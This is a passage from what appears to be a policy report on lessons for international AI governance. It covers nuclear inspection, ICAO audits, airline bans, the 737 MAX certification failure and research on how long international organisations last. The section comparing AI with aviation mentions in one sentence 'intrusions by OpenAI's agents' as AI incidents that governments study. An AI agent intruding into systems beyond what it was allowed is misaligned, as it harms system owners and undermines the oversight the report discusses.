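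Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether WANO works. The owner of the Fukushima plant was a member but had not built adequate protection against a large tsunami. After the accident, WANO made its reviews more frequent and paid more attention to severe accidents. In the United States, the operators' association has more leverage, because an insurer considers its ratings when setting premiums and a national regulator can close a plant. WANO has no comparable power across its whole membership.

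### Why the agency lasted, and what it achieved

At first, countries accepted IAEA inspectors they did not want because they needed American fuel. Suppliers lost some of this leverage as more countries, including North Korea, learned to build their own plants. Inspections also rely on nuclear material being physical, which lets inspectors compare a declaration with the actual stock. An AI developer, however, can copy a model and leave the original in place, so comparing receipts with shipments would not reveal the copy.

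The agency's early history is the clearest evidence that great-power backing matters. Its Statute was the same before and after 1963, but it began inspecting on a large scale only after the Soviet Union stopped opposing it and the United States started sending it work. The two powers mostly kept their other quarrels out of its meetings for the rest of the Cold War. In 2026 Russia and China voted against the United States over Iran, so although the agency can still report a violation, a common response is less likely.

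Members also benefited from staying in the agency. By the mid-1990s it ran a programme of training, equipment and expert advice worth about $60 million a year, mainly for developing countries. The leading nuclear states had nearly permanent seats on the Board, which held most of the power. These benefits helped keep the agency going even when its inspectors had little to do. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, five years after it opened.

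An organisation can therefore survive for a long time without doing its most important job. The agency is almost 70 years old, and far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could build them, but the agency is not the only reason. Fischer himself thinks that countries' security needs mattered more than American secrecy or suppliers' controls. Many of the countries that gave up the option of building nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

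Inspection probably still made it easier for a government to give up the option of building a bomb, because it could see some evidence that its neighbours had done the same. This benefit is hard to measure, since nobody knows which countries would otherwise have built one. The failures are easier to see. Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, through a revolution and several wars, and inspectors still visit Bushehr, but they cannot say where the country's enriched uranium is.

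## Aviation safety

Like the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, cannot punish governments. Governments still have a strong reason to follow its safety rules, because the United States and the European Union restrict airlines from countries that don't. Both can do this because an airline needs a foreign country's permission to fly there, and governments have mostly exchanged those permissions through bilateral agreements since the 1940s.

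### The Chicago conference and the Bermuda Agreement

Representatives of 54 countries met in Chicago in November 1944 to plan air transport after the war, according to ICAO's *International Civil Aviation Conference*. The resulting Chicago Convention confirmed that each state controls the airspace above its territory. Flying's *Commercial Aviation Turns 80* (2024) says that 52 states signed it that December. The convention also created ICAO and committed its members to make their technical rules as uniform as practicable, on matters such as pilots' licences, radio procedures and the airworthiness of aircraft.

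The delegates could not agree on commercial routes. The United States had most of the world's long-range transport aircraft and wanted its airlines to compete freely. Britain, which had spent the war building bombers and fighters, wanted an international authority to share out flights and control fares. The Spectator's *The Bermuda Agreement* (1946) complained that the Chicago conference had done little more than show how far apart the two governments were. A side agreement let airlines fly over other members' territory and land there to refuel, and more than 130 states have joined it. Few states joined a second agreement, which covered carrying passengers between countries, and the United States itself gave notice to leave in 1946.

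By then Britain and the United States had made their own agreement, reached in Bermuda on 11 February and included in the UK Government's *Final Act of the Civil Aviation Conference* (1946). According to Time's *The Air Clears*, the Americans accepted that a conference of airlines would set minimum fares on North Atlantic routes, subject to review by the two governments. In return, the British stopped trying to limit the number of American flights. They also let American airlines pick up passengers in Britain and take them on to other countries.

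That September the two governments announced that they would follow the Bermuda principles in new agreements with other countries. They thought the same principles could be the basis of a multilateral agreement, according to the US State Department's *Circular telegram* (1946). Many later bilateral agreements copied Bermuda, but a conference in Geneva in 1947 failed to agree on a multilateral version. In 1976 Britain gave notice to end the Bermuda agreement because it thought American airlines were getting too much of the traffic, and the two countries negotiated a replacement within a year.

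Governments probably handled technical rules and routes differently because they had different things at stake in each. An aircraft flying from London to Singapore crosses many countries, and its crew needs the same radio procedures in all of them. Governments gain from a common procedure, and it matters much less whose version they choose. But the right to land in New York is worth far more than the right to land in a small city, so a government that gave every country the same access would lose its bargaining power. In a statement published by the Truman Library (1946), Harry Truman also blamed security, sovereignty and national prestige for the difficulty of these agreements. Rixen explains tax treaties with much the same distinction between technical problems and the division of gains.

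The distinction isn't absolute. The European Union opened a common market to its members' airlines in the 1990s, so governments can agree on routes multilaterally if they already share laws and a court. Safety rules can also cost some countries' manufacturers more than others', which gives their governments a reason to argue about the rules.

### Standards, differences and audits

ICAO now has 193 members. Its technical standards are in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, and its Council of 36 states can change these annexes by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object, so governments don't have to ratify an amended treaty each time the technology changes.

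A government that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, under Article 38 of the Convention. This makes demanding standards easier to adopt, because a reluctant state can report a difference instead of blocking the standard. The notice should also warn foreign airlines where local practice departs from the common rule. However, only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting differences, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. About 80% have trouble publishing the significant ones in the manuals that pilots use. A government that reports no differences may be following every standard or may lack the staff to check.

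Under Article 33, members must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences. Otherwise an aircraft might need a separate inspection in every country it visited. The duty applies only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum, so other governments need to know whether they are.

ICAO has audited its members since 1999 to find out. Besides a country's laws and inspectors, the auditors check whether it gets safety problems fixed. They work from a standard list, which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and calculate a score:

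score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone look up a country's score and compare it with others. The score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers, so a country with 490 out of 700 would score 70%. It measures how well the government oversees aviation, so a careful airline can come from a country with a low score.

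By the start of 2025, ICAO had audited 187 members, which together oversee 99% of international air traffic. ICAO announced in July 2026 that the average score had reached 69% in 2025. But ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) counts only 20 audits and related activities in 2025, with seven postponements. At that rate, it would take almost ten years to reach every member once. The official who now runs the monitoring work wants ICAO to consider a time limit on old results.

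### How American and European restrictions support the rules

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then began to ask whether foreign governments were supervising their airlines properly. FAA inspectors made trial visits to 12 countries before the agency formally started a programme to assess this supervision in August 1992.

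The FAA rates a country's regulator, not its airlines, against ICAO's standards, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. A country that meets them is in Category 1. A country goes into Category 2 if, for example, it lacks the necessary laws or its inspectors are poorly trained. Its airlines then cannot start flying to the United States, and any that already do cannot add services, according to Fodor's. The other government has already accepted ICAO's standards, so a downgrade is harder to dismiss as American interference than it would be if the FAA used its own. Air services agreements now commonly contain a safety clause that lets either side restrict the other's airlines on the same grounds.

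ICAO's compulsory audits began seven years after the American programme. ICAO attributes them to a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and 1990s. The American ratings may also have contributed, because governments that disliked being rated by the United States had a reason to prefer a common audit.

The origin of the European list is better documented. After an Egyptian airliner crashed in January 2004, killing all 148 people on board, the European Commission proposed to publish the bans that individual EU countries had imposed. A few weeks later, some of those countries banned a foreign airline, which moved its flights to airports just across the border and bused its passengers there. Those countries' own airlines also suffered retaliation, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019). A series of fatal crashes in August 2005 increased the pressure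 to act, and the EU adopted a common list of banned airlines in March 2006. A common ban was harder to evade and exposed no single country to retaliation.

The table compares the three schemes.

| | US ratings | ICAO audits | EU Air Safety List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1992 | 1999 | 2006 |
| Assesses | Governments | Governments | Airlines and governments |
| Result of a poor assessment | No new or expanded flights to the United States | Low published score | Ban or restrictions throughout the EU |
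| Main strength | Access to a large market | Covers nearly every country | Access to a large market, hard to evade |
| Main weakness | One government can change the rules alone | No power to stop flights | Little effect on airlines that don't fly to Europe |

The weakness of the American scheme has shown in practice. The FAA changed its policy in September 2022 and suspended the change two years later because the people it affected found it unclear (Aviation Week, 2024).

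The European list affected poor countries most. In November 2026 the EU was banning 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, and 12 of those countries were in Africa, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). A ban on all of a country's airlines may include safe ones. The EU offers help, including €2 million set aside for Tanzania, according to TanzaniaInvest's *EU Ban on 34 Tanzania Airlines Remains in Place* (2026). But a willing government that cannot afford enough inspectors will still struggle to get its airlines off the list.

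### Whether the ratings changed what governments do

ICAO, which has the largest set of figures, compared 159 states' scores and found that the average rose from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024. The score for having qualified technical staff rose by almost 15 points, to 63%, while the score for resolving safety problems rose by only two points, to 57%. Governments seem to have found it easier to write rules and train people than to make airlines fix safety problems.

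ICAO also compared successive audits of the same state. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15, for an overall average gain of about five points. ICAO takes this as a sign that its audits work, but it audits nearly every state, so there was no comparison group. It also chooses which states to visit partly by their earlier results. If it returned sooner to states with unusually bad scores, some of those scores would have risen by chance. Falls as large as 15 points also mean that either oversight can deteriorate quickly or the audits don't measure it very reliably.

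Individual success stories can also mislead because some scores come from validation missions, in which ICAO's experts check whether a state has corrected the faults they found earlier. These missions are much more likely to raise a score than to lower it. Nigeria's score rose from 70% in 2023 to 91% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026), but the second figure came from a validation mission. Nigeria probably did improve, though a new full audit would be stronger evidence.

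The European Commission (2019) evaluated its own list for the years 2006 to 2017 and concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs. The study covered all 28 countries then in the EU and seven others, including Pakistan and Zambia. However, all seven outside countries had been involved in or affected by the EU's measures, so the study could not compare them with similar countries that had never faced a ban. The Commission also argued that the list deters bad practice, because only a small fraction of the many cases it has investigated ended in a ban. Some governments may have fixed their problems to avoid a ban, but others may never have had serious problems.

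Mexico is a clearer case of a government responding to a downgrade. The FAA moved it to Category 2 on 25 May 2021, after an assessment and several months of talks (described by Airport Technology). Mexican airlines could no longer add flights to the United States, their most important foreign market, while American airlines could still add flights between the two countries. Mexico amended its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023 (AviTrader, 2023). Kyrgyzstan took much longer. The EU banned its airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban only in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026). Mexico had more money and far more to lose, and either could explain why it recovered faster.

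Showing that the ratings prevented crashes is even harder. According to ICAO, there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than there would have been at the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. But aircraft, engines and cockpit warning systems improved at the same time, and fatal accidents had been falling before the audits began. ICAO itself gives the audits only part of the credit. The cases of Mexico and Kyrgyzstan are decent evidence that restrictions get a government's attention, especially if it has a lot of traffic at stake, but almost no evidence of how many lives that saved.

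### Bilateral agreements on aircraft designs

Article 33 covers the certificate that a country issues for each aircraft registered there. When a French airline buys an American aircraft and registers it in France, European regulators have to be satisfied that the design is safe. They could repeat years of testing or rely on the FAA's.

Bilateral aviation safety agreements set out how far two aviation authorities rely on each other. The authorities first study each other's laws, staff and methods. Their governments then sign a general agreement, and the authorities negotiate detailed procedures that list which approvals each will accept outright and which it will review. A manufacturer gets its design certified by its home authority. The importing authority then validates the certificate, concentrating on new or unusual features and on points where the two sets of rules differ. Afterwards,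 the authorities tell each other about defects that appear in service. The agreement between the United States and the EU has worked roughly like this since 2011.

Bilateral aviation safety agreements supplement the Chicago system. ICAO's standards give both sides a common minimum, but only a few countries design large airliners, and their regulators need to know much more about each other than they can learn from a general audit. Two experienced regulators can build that knowledge over many projects. It would make little sense for all 193 ICAO members to negotiate the same procedures.

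### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and European regulators validated it the same month. They had good reasons to rely on the FAA, which had decades of experience with Boeing and direct access to its engineers. The MAX was also a new version of an aircraft that had been flying since 1967, so much of the design was familiar.

Boeing had added software that could push the nose down in certain conditions, because the new engines changed how the aircraft handled. The software relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to understand why. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

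Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA, but the FAA had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the software. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that nobody had assessed the software as a complete system. The bilateral agreements had avoided a lot of duplicate work, but they had also removed some chances for a second regulator to notice the mistake. A second regulator might not have noticed it anyway, because European reviewers with more time would still have started from Boeing's description of the software, which understated what it could do.

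China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Britain, the EU and many others followed on 12 March, while the FAA was still saying that it had no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day. Regulators had usually followed the authority of the country that designed an aircraft, so acting before the FAA was a break with normal practice, but it was legal. A government that accepts another's certificate still controls its own airspace, and can close it to an aircraft within hours if it stops trusting the certificate.

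Regulators also decided separately when to let the 737 MAX return to service. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. The European agency followed in January 2021, after carrying out its own test flights and reviewing parts of the design unrelated to the faulty software. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. Relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened by then, so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

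Recognition has since become more cautious. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees and required companies to disclose more about safety-critical systems. European officials said they would examine new American designs more independently, but they kept the bilateral agreement. When a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft and the European agency adopted its order almost immediately. This was an easy case because no airline in the EU was flying the affected version, but it suggests that European regulators still trusted the FAA's warnings, even if they had become more careful about accepting American assurances that an aircraft was safe.

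An AI institute that relied on a partner's test results could run into the same problem. If the British institute accepted an American report on a model, and the Americans had relied on the developer's account of how the model was trained, both governments would have approved the model based on that account. The institutes could reduce this risk by repeating a sample of each other's tests, ideally the most important ones, but this would use up some of the time that mutual recognition is supposed to save.

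### How far AI resembles aviation

Some proposals for an AI agency would copy ICAO by certifying how well states regulate their AI developers. ICAO's system benefited from a shared interest in safety, products that change slowly, a long record of accidents and states' control of their airspace. In AI, the interest in safety is only partly shared, and the other three conditions are mostly absent.

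Airlines, manufacturers and governments all lose when an airliner crashes. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, though the risk of such a loss had not prevented them. AI developers also want to avoid a disaster they would be blamed for. But much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on people who never used it, and a government might want some of the same abilities for its own armed forces. The Chicago Convention avoided the equivalent problem by covering only civil aircraft. An AI agreement could also exclude military systems, but the line would be harder to draw because the same model may serve both a bank and an intelligence agency.

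AI developers release new models much faster than regulators certify aircraft or write aviation standards. The 737 MAX took about five years to certify, and ICAO usually needs around two years to turn a proposal into a standard. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 less than three months later. An agency could still set standards for things that change slowly, such as how a developer keeps records, reports incidents or decides whether to release a model. Detailed tests for particular models would go out of date too quickly, and so would audit scores for AI regulators, which would be worthless after ten years.

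Aviation regulators also know a lot about how aircraft fail. In 2025 there were 85 accidents on about 38 million commercial flights, or 2.2 per million departures, and ICAO can identify which kinds of accident killed the most people. Governments can study AI incidents, such as the intrusions by OpenAI's agents, but they have no agreed definition of an accident and no count of how often models are used in comparable conditions. Without those, they cannot tell whether a stricter rule has made accidents rarer. This gap should shrink if governments start collecting reports. Aviation's record is also less complete than its reputation suggests, because fewer than half of states have an independent body to investigate accidents.

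Control of airspace is the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. Airliners are large and land at known airports, so a government can keep them out. People can use AI models over the internet, and can download some, such as Llama 3.1, and run them anywhere. Governments can instead forbid companies to sell a model to local customers, refuse to buy it themselves, or restrict the chips and data centres that run it. These measures work better against large companies with a business to protect than against copies of a model that are already circulating.

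Bargaining power is also distributed differently in AI. The United States could shut out airlines from a badly regulated country because American travellers had plenty of other airlines to choose from. But a country that banned American AI models over weak oversight in Washington would lose access to some of the best AI available. Tanzania could hardly accept that, but the EU might, because its market is large enough that the developers would want to keep it. The EU's experience with the airline that moved its passengers by bus suggests that its members would have to act together.

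## Statistical studies of how long agreements and organisations last

Case histories mostly cover organisations that survived, so they make international organisations look sturdier than they are. ICAO and the IAEA have each lasted roughly seventy years or more, which is one reason people still write about them. Far fewer people have heard of the International Secretariat for the Unification of Pharmacological Terms, which began in 1902, planned to standardise drug names, and stopped work during the First World War. Some political scientists have tried to correct this bias by counting every organisation they can find, including the failures.

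### How many organisations have died

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, tracked 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings. She counted an organisation as dead if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, another body replaced or absorbed it, or it showed no activity for ten years. By this definition, 218 (39%) had died by 2015.

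Half of the organisations that ceased to exist did so within twenty years of their founding, and those that ceased to exist had lasted 23 years on average. A new organisation is likely to last longer than that, because the average leaves out the 343 that were still going. Other bodies sometimes continued the work. Successors took over from 61 organisations, as the United Nations did from the League of Nations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. About a fifth of the original 561 ended without a successor or merger, through dissolution, inactivity or expiry.

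Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compared different kinds of organisation using a hazard model, which estimates the risk that an existing organisation will end in a given year. Technical and scientific bodies had about 60% of the risk of comparable economic ones (the coefficient was −0.507, and e⁻⁰·⁵⁰⁷ ≈ 0.60). Security organisations were nearly 80% more likely than economic ones to end without a successor.

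Larger organisations also lasted longer, with each extra member cutting the risk of death by about 3%. She warns that the causation may partly run the other way, since organisations that work well attract members. The First World War allows a cleaner comparison because she could count members before it began. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 had died by 1929. The survivors had an average of 14 members at the start of the war, compared with seven for those that died. Only two of the 19 technical bodies died, but both security organisations did. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with the larger sample.

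Her later *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading cause of death. The biggest organisations seem to withstand such shocks better, since *The Death of Major International Organizations* found that only 21 major ones had died since 1815.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni had to exclude bilateral bodies, informal bodies and those created by other organisations, which is the main weakness of her data for anyone interested in AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI belongs to the last group, because the General Assembly set it up. She cites earlier research on the years 1981 to 1992 that found a significantly higher death rate among bodies created by other organisations than among those founded directly by states.

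### Organisations that exist but do little

An organisation that meets only once a decade can still pass the ten-year test. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured how active international economic organisations had been since 1950. About 52% were alive and functioning, 10% were essentially dead, and 38% were "zombies", which still existed but showed little activity. If other fields are similar, a count of surviving organisations greatly overstates how many are active.

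Inactive organisations sometimes become active again. The Arab Maghreb Union stopped holding meetings in 1994 and resumed in 2012, so a researcher applying the ten-year rule in 2005 would have wrongly classified it as defunct.

Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. Good staff probably do help, but talented people also avoid organisations that seem to be failing, which may explain part of the relationship. Her sample also covers only economic organisations, which often compete for the same officials, so staff quality may matter more for them than for other organisations.

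### What happens when members leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across more than 500 organisations. About half of the countries that left later returned, and by some calculations governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. A country was more likely to withdraw if its preferences had moved away from those of other members or its power was declining.

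They found no rise in withdrawals in recent years. They relied mainly on news reports, which probably missed some obscure early exits. Missing early exits would make withdrawals appear to rise over time, so this gap makes the finding more convincing.

International organisations rarely die because members leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. Of these, 136 died, not counting those that were replaced or merged. Withdrawals in general had no clear effect on the risk of death. The risk was about five times as high when a founding member left, but the exit of an economically powerful member seemed to help the organisation survive.

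The findings about founders and powerful members are much less certain than they sound, because only 7% of the deaths (about ten organisations) followed any withdrawal. The estimate for powerful members is so extreme that it probably reflects a shortage of cases. Fewer than 1% of organisations died in a typical year, so even if withdrawals by powerful states had no effect, we would expect less than one death in the year after every 100 of them. An earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, reported that the risk of death rose with the share of members leaving, but the published version found no significant effect.

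Members can also leave because an organisation is already in decline. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982, as new technology was reducing demand for tin. The council could not keep the price up and ended in 1990, but it might well have failed even if both countries had stayed.

### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Donald Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's *Exit from International Organizations* (2025). In January 2026 he announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. The number is unprecedented, but in an analysis published by the United Nations University, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful of the 66 are formal organisations, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. The United States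 belongs to about 90 formal organisations. Some bodies on the list, including the United Nations University, have no member states.

The United States announced its more important departures separately. It has left the World Health Organization and is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, on 31 December 2026. It has left UNESCO and rejoined twice before. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of the 12 shut down, and it rejoined six.

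This record suggests that the health agency will survive. But the United States was both a founder and the richest member, so the study's two findings about important members suggest opposite outcomes. Even if the agency survives, it may be harmed. The UN Industrial Development Organization still exists, but it lost a quarter of its budget and had to cut staff when the United States left in 1996. Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries had followed by 2017.

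An AI organisation could probably survive an American exit too, and its remaining members might find it easier to agree, but they would be setting rules for an industry located mostly in the United States.

### Exit clauses and expiry dates

The best-known evidence on the design of agreements comes from *The Continent of International Law* (2016) by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series. The sample includes bilateral agreements, which most research on organisations leaves out. She recorded each agreement's terms on matters such as duration, withdrawal and disputes, and found that governments tended to choose a fixed term when they were unsure how an agreement's benefits would turn out.

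Koremenos studied the terms of agreements rather than how long they lasted, so her data explain why exit clauses exist but not what effect they have. The Treaty Series also contains only agreements that governments registered as binding, which excludes texts like the US-UK memorandum on AI.

A simple comparison of agreements with and without exit clauses would be misleading, because governments ask for exit clauses when they expect to need them. Among organisations founded between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where a majority can outvote a member than where every decision must be unanimous. If countries left organisations with exit clauses more often, the clauses might have made leaving easier, or the members might have been right to worry about being outvoted.

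An exit clause may help keep a country in an organisation. Most organisations require six months to a year between a country announcing its withdrawal and leaving. In 2018 the United States said it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms for international mail. It negotiated lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. The option of leaving may have given it more influence over the rates, and the waiting period gave it time to finish the talks while it was still a member.

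An agreement with an expiry date ends unless governments act to renew it. The United States and Brazil left the Tin Council just by not signing the next agreement. Of the 218 organisations that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni records as having ended, only four did so because their founding treaty expired. But few organisations have a fixed term, so this is weak evidence of how risky a fixed term is.

Nobody has shown whether exit clauses make agreements last longer or end sooner. The postal case makes it plausible that a clause with a notice period does more good than harm, at least when the other members are willing to bargain.

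### Formal and informal bodies

Informal intergovernmental organisations hold repeated meetings of ministers or other senior officials but have no treaty or secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Cooperation under Autonomy*, identified 149 created since 1815, including the G20. They call these bodies "remarkably durable" because governments could easily abandon them or make them formal but generally keep them informal for long periods.

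This is decent evidence that an arrangement can last without a treaty, but it does not show that informal bodies last as long as formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal acknowledge that their search may favour established bodies that leave records. A group of ministers that met three times in 1965 and then stopped would be easy to miss. Most of the informal bodies are also fairly young, because governments began creating them in large numbers only in the 1980s.

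Even basic facts about informal organisations depend on how "informal" is defined. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* counts any organisation founded with a non-binding text as informal, and finds that informal organisations make up a third of those now operating and are about as large as formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal find that informal organisations are typically smaller. Their definition excludes networks of lower-level officials dealing with technical matters, so it would probably include the AI summits but not the network of AI institutes.

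A fair comparison of formal and informal bodies would also have to account for which subjects governments choose to handle informally. In Vabulas and Snidal's data, 32% of informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal ones. Security organisations end more often, so informal bodies could appear less durable even if informality were not the cause.

This is called selection, and an example with invented figures shows how badly it can mislead. Suppose governments make 100 technical agreements and 100 security agreements, using formal texts for 80 of the technical agreements but only 20 of the security ones. After twenty years, 80% of the technical agreements and 40% of the security agreements survive, and formality makes no difference within either group.

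| | Technical agreements surviving | Security agreements surviving | Total surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |
| Informal | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 48 of 100 |

Whether an agreement was formal made no difference to its survival. Among technical agreements, and likewise among security agreements, formal and informal ones survived at the same rate. Formal agreements had a higher survival rate overall, 72% to 48%, because a larger share of them were of the type that lasts longer.

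Eilstrup-Sangiovanni makes that kind of adjustment using six broad categories. But a category such as security may contain both a hotline and a ban on missiles, which place very different demands on governments. If states put their easiest promises into their strongest agreements, as Downs and colleagues suspected, an agreement may still last because its promises are easy to keep rather than because of its design.

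Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments may add tough enforcement where they most expect cheating, just as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients. Agreements with enforcement would then perform poorly even if the enforcement helped.

### Bilateral and multilateral agreements

There is much less evidence on whether bilateral agreements outlast multilateral ones. The studies by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, and by Vabulas and Snidal cover only organisations with at least three member states, so they leave out bilateral arrangements. Koremenos's sample does not record how long agreements last.

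A comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because a bilateral agreement ends when either party leaves. Suppose each member of any agreement has a 2% chance of leaving each year and never returns. An agreement between two countries would have about a 45% chance of lasting twenty years. A ten-member organisation that needed only three members to continue would have a more than 99% chance, although it would have lost three members on average by then.

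The larger organisation is safer in this example only because it can lose members and still count as surviving. That matters a lot if any three members can do the work, as they might when drafting guidance on AI testing, but less if the work depends on one country. If the United States stopped cooperating on access to unreleased models, a network of the other nine members would still count as surviving but could do little about American models before their release.

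### Whether treaties achieve their aims

An agreement can last for decades without changing anything. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and pooled the results of 82 of them. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average.

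Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no benefit. This is discouraging for AI, where the Hiroshima AI Process, for example, relies on voluntary reports by developers and has no penalties.

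Enforcement does not seem to reliably drive members away. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no link between tough enforcement and withdrawal. They also cite two studies of whether organisations with more authority lose more members, one of which found a link and one of which did not.

The average result for treaties should not be read as proof that most of them are useless. The studies measured very different things, from trade to child labour, so Hoffman and colleagues converted each result into a z-statistic:

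z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, usually shrinks as the number of observations grows. A tiny effect in a big study can therefore have a larger z than a large effect in a small one. The pooled figures are a better guide to whether researchers could detect an effect than to how big it was. Good data are easier to find on trade than on whether a security treaty prevented a war, which could explain part of trade's advantage.

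Selection is a problem here too. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results of any treaty in the review and was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic rewards while facing few consequences for ignoring them. A treaty could then look harmful only because it attracted governments that were already behaving badly.

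The enforcement result probably deserves some weight despite these problems. If governments add enforcement where they expect the most cheating, the data would tend to understate its benefits. But they may instead accept enforcement only where they already mean to comply, and then its benefits would be overstated. Evidence from aviation supports the view that enforcement helps, since Mexico changed its law after the United States restricted Mexican airlines.

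Smaller negotiations also seemed to produce more effective treaties, though Poirier and Hoffman call the relationship only suggestive. Large groups may weaken a text to get everyone's agreement. They may also tend to take on harder problems, such as climate change, and it is hard to separate the two explanations with the data.

Studies that measured agreements' effects from signature found larger effects than studies that measured them from ratification or entry into force. The negotiations may have changed how officials behaved, which would suggest that non-binding agreements on AI could do so too. Or governments may have signed when they were already planning to change their behaviour.

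### Why these averages may mislead about AI

AI safety involves both technical and security work, and technical and security organisations have nearly opposite survival records in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. Writing guidance on how to report a test result resembles the work of the technical bodies that have survived since the nineteenth century. Inspecting an unreleased model that could help an army break into foreign networks is much more like security work. An average across all fields would therefore underestimate how long an organisation that writes guidance would last, and probably overestimate how long one that inspects models would.

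The historical averages also include many organisations that ended for reasons with no obvious parallel in AI. The Union of Banana Exporting Countries lasted from 1974 to 1996, and organisations like it were vulnerable to changes in the market for a single crop or metal. Many African organisations ended around the time of decolonisation. The share of existing organisations that ended also varied by decade, from 29% in the 1940s to 5% in the 1980s, so a forecast for AI depends heavily on which past decade the 2030s resemble.

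An even bigger difference is that most international organisations can manage without any particular member, while AI agreements depend on a few countries and their companies. A government can remain a member after its companies stop providing models, and a count of members would not show the change.

The AI arrangements are too young for most of these methods. Under the ten-year rule, a body that last met in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, would still count as alive for most of 2033. In August 2026 Gray proposed a quicker test, which compares an organisation's recent meetings and activities with its past record to distinguish life, stagnation, change and decline. Outsiders could apply it to the network of AI institutes, whose meetings are public, but less easily to the US-UK partnership, because the American centre no longer publishes its assessments of models.

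## Proposals for an international AI body

Two United Nations bodies on AI started work in 2026, and China has signed a treaty with more than thirty other countries to found a third organisation. None of the three can test a model or give orders to a developer. Other governments have called for a stronger institution, and researchers have proposed designs for one, mostly based on institutions in nuclear energy, aviation and banking.

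### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

| | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Open to all governments, companies and other groups | 38 founding states, including China, Russia and Brazil |
| Powers | One report a year | Discussion, for up to two days a year | Training, joint projects and coordination of standards |
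| Funding | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts | Members' contributions, gifts and revenue from projects |
| Legal status | General Assembly resolution | General Assembly resolution | Treaty, not in force on 10 November 2026 |

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the panel and the Dialogue. No more than two panel members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel's annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and neither body may address military AI.

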